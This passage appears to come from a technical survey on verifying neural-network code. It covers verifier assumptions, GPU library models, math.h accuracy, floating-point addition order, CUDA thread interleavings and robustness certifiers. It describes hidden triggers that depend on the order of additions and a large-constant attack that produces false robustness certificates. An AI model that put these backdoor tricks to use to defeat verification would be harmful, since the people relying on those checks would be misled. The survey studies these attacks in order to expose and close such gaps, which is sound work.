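Layers that rescale their inputs by dividing by the standard deviation can divide by zero, because the standard deviation is zero when all the inputs are equal. Many implementations add a small constant to the divisor to prevent this, but the constant may round to zero in a coarse fixed-point format.

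Both commands also include `--force-malloc-success`, which makes ESBMC assume that every memory allocation succeeds. The verdicts therefore do not cover what the program does when memory runs out.

The remedy is to run the verifier again with the checks enabled and the output assertion removed. This should take much less work than the main proof, because most array indices in network code depend only on loop counters. The index into the sigmoid's lookup table is an exception, since it depends on the neuron's weighted sum.

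Manino and colleagues note that errors in converting numbers between types have caused accidents, including the loss of a $370 million rocket. A proof about the network's mathematics would not reveal such an error.

### Models of GPU libraries

Sena and colleagues wrote their operational models of cuBLAS and cuDNN from Nvidia's documentation, and they acknowledge that the models are not exact reproductions. They checked the models with conformance testing, running the model and the original library on the same inputs and comparing the results.

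They call this comparison exhaustive, but it can cover only a small sample. Two 2-by-2 matrices of 32-bit floats already have 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of values. The choice of test cases therefore matters, as the 2020 listing for cuDNN's activation function shows. The function takes two scaling factors, α and β. For an input x and the sigmoid σ, Nvidia's library returns

α·σ(x) + β·(old output)

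while the printed model returns β·σ(α·x).

| α | β | Old output | Library | Printed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | σ(x) | σ(x) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | σ(x) + 0.5 | σ(x) |
| 1 | 0 | any | σ(x) | 0 |

A test that used only the first row would find no difference. The last row shows the usual way to call the function, and in that case the printed model returns 0 for every neuron. The mistake may exist only in the listing, since the network in MATLAB also misclassified the adversarial images that ESBMC found.

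The 2019 listing for matrix multiplication has a similar fault. It sets the running sum to 0 only once, before the loops, so each entry of the result would include the products of the entries before it. A test with a single output would not detect this, but any test with two nonzero outputs would. The 2020 version resets the sum for every entry.

A proof that the model and the library always agree would be better than testing, but Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix-multiplication algorithms equivalent for tensors larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

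Another option is to avoid the library. Manino and colleagues converted their networks with onnx2c and keras2c, which produce plain C for microcontrollers. If a developer deploys the same C code that the verifier checked, the matrix arithmetic needs no operational model.

### The ambiguity of math.h

Plain C code may still call the standard mathematics library, math.h. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, requires only a few operations, such as addition, division and square root. Functions such as the exponential are optional, though a conforming version must round its result correctly. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these functions, and even of basic arithmetic, to each implementation, so a verifier has no single definition of `expf` to follow. The newer C23 standard moves closer to IEEE 754.

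CBMC uses arbitrary values for the results of most of these functions, sometimes within a suitable range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. These values cause false violations, but they also make a "safe" verdict stronger, because the proof holds for every library whose results stay in that range. If the verifier is given the source code of one library instead, it no longer considers impossible values, but its verdict holds only for that library, so the deployed program should use the same one.

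Manino and colleagues tried the CORE-MATH library as well as MUSL on the 180 benchmark programs that call such functions. CORE-MATH rounds correctly and its algorithms have formal proofs, whereas MUSL's results may have small rounding errors. The table gives the number of "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts, right or wrong, on these 180 programs, followed by the number of wrong verdicts on all 912.

| Verifier | Verdicts, no library | Verdicts, MUSL | Verdicts, CORE-MATH | Wrong, no library | Wrong, MUSL | Wrong, CORE-MATH |
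|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 169 | 57 | 120 | 121 | 25 | 69 |
| Pinaka | 127 | 58 | 67 | 82 | 5 | 24 |
| ESBMC | 66 | 54 | 35 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 13 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 3 | 37 | 7 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 27 | 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

CORE-MATH removed fewer of CBMC's and Pinaka's false reports than MUSL did. PeSCo and CPAchecker gave more verdicts with MUSL, but many of the new ones were wrong. PeSCo's wrong "safe" verdicts, the more dangerous kind of mistake, rose from 10 to 27. UAutomizer stopped giving verdicts, even on programs that used none of the added functions.

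CORE-MATH has the clearer specification but was harder for ESBMC to analyze. Its functions often compute in 64 bits and then round to 32, which Manino and colleagues think also limited CPAchecker and PeSCo. The researchers had to leave out CORE-MATH's sine and cosine because they use 128-bit arithmetic, which most verifiers don't support.

### Compilers and the order of additions

A compiler can change the result of a calculation even when the source code and the libraries stay the same. Many processors can multiply and add in one fused step, which rounds once instead of twice. In 32-bit floats, for example,

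(1 + 2⁻¹²) × (1 + 2⁻¹²) − (1 + 2⁻¹¹)

is 0 if the processor rounds the product first, but 2⁻²⁴ if it uses the fused step. Some compiler settings also allow additions in a different order.

Graphics processors change the order of additions more freely, because many threads add parts of a sum at the same time. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check the results of neural-network computations, attributes differences between runs to this order, to the merging of several operations into one, and to scheduling. The 25 products for a single neuron in the vowel network can be added in about 10³⁰ different orders, and a C program specifies only one.

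In the 2021 paper, Sena and colleagues compared a plain loop with a version that adds the products in pairs. The verdicts were the same apart from one timeout, and the team concluded that the order of the additions does not affect their method. But they tested only fixed-point networks, where the order of wrap-around additions makes no difference, so the result does not apply to floating-point code.

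An attacker can exploit the order of floating-point additions. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in theory but change their behaviour in a chosen computing environment, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect them. A simplified trigger is a neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in 32-bit floats. The sum is 0 in that order but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Later layers can use this value to decide whether to swap the scores of two classes.

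Interval arithmetic with careful rounding can still miss the value a deployed network computes if it considers only one order of addition. When the two large numbers cancel first, the interval for the trigger neuron contains only 1, but a deployed network that uses the other order gets 0 for that neuron.

A harness could cover every order of addition by adding an arbitrary but limited error to each neuron's sum, as described for lookup tables. By standard error analysis, rounding and adding n products of 32-bit floats in any order gives an error of at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, provided nothing overflows or becomes extremely small. For 25 products, the factor is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. For the trigger neuron, the error limit is about 6, so the harness would cover both positions of the switch. As with the tables, this would produce more false violations.

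Developers can also try to keep the order of additions the same. *TAO* mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a system adds numbers, and libraries that always give the same result. It notes that making results reproducible slows computation and takes engineering effort. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

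### Threads on a graphics processor

Parallel code can also contain errors that depend on timing. A CUDA program runs a function, called a kernel, in many threads at once, and the steps of different threads can interleave in many ways. *Verifying CUDA Programs using SMT-Based Context-Bounded Model Checking* (Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2016) describes how ESBMC-GPU handles this. The tool goes through the possible interleavings one by one and gives each to the solver without fixing the values of the program's unknown inputs. A context bound limits how often execution may switch between threads.

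In one example, two threads write to a two-element array, but the kernel mistakenly adds 1 to each thread's position, so the second thread writes past the end. ESBMC-GPU explored 40 interleavings and found a violation in six of them.

Many interleavings lead to the same result, for instance when each thread writes to its own element. ESBMC-GPU skips these duplicates. This reduced the total time on a set of test programs from 16 hours to 3, and considering only two threads reduced it to about 11 minutes.

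These savings limit what a "safe" verdict means. The experiments used one block of two threads and allowed between two and four switches between threads, so they would miss an error that needs five. They would also miss an out-of-bounds write in a kernel where each thread writes to its own position in a two-element array, if the real program starts three threads. Pereira and colleagues argue that two threads are enough to expose typical conflicts over shared data. This is reasonable for finding errors, but checking two threads does not prove that a program with a thousand threads is safe.

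ESBMC-GPU judged 117 of 154 test programs correctly, missed errors in 2, raised false alarms on 3 and did not support the other 32. Its models leave out the different kinds of memory on a graphics processor.

For neural-network code, a "safe" verdict does not rule out timing errors inside cuBLAS either. The printed model of the library replaces Nvidia's parallel matrix multiplication with three ordinary nested loops, so checking interleavings of the user's program cannot reveal such errors. The 2021 work avoids the issue by covering only single-threaded C and leaves parallel code for later.

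### Verifiers that work with real numbers

Verifiers that treat a network as a function on the real numbers avoid most of these details and can handle far larger networks than ESBMC. But they prove properties of an idealised network, and rounding can make those properties fail in the deployed one.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this by finding inputs that contradict the proofs of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues note that this attack requires the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision, while their own attack does not.

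Murray tested whether a more cautious method is also vulnerable. The method starts from the network's margin, which is the score of the winning class minus the score of another class. It then computes a number L, the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. The network is robust within a distance ε if, for every other class,

margin > L·ε

Since L is usually an overestimate, the method rejects many robust inputs. The overestimate might have been large enough to offset rounding errors. Murray used an existing certifier (a program that performs this test) that is formally proven correct and computes with exact fractions, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network.

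The certifier issued false certificates, but for networks with ordinary training they appeared only at tiny distances, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit floats. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the distances researchers normally use.

Murray then altered the networks with an attack that adds a large constant, such as one million, to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers, these changes almost exactly cancel. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floats are 1/16 apart, so a value of 0.3 becomes 0.3125 after the constant is added and removed. The attack increased the rounding errors in the output about a millionfold but reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

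| Images | Distance ε | False certificates, original network | False certificates, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | none found | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | none found | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.141 | none found | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certificates issued. The search does not find every false certificate, so the true percentages may be higher. The original networks appear safe in practice only because their rounding errors happen to be small, and the certifier does not check that they are.

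A larger L cannot fix the problem, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance D for rounding:

margin > L·ε + D

D has to cover every input within distance ε, and the method also checks that no number overflows. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input, and Murray used it on a test set of 500,000 inputs. The allowance caused few correct certificates to be rejected except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of them.

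The method requires activation functions that cause no rounding of their own, such as ReLU, so it does not cover the sigmoid. Murray proved the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has no such proof.
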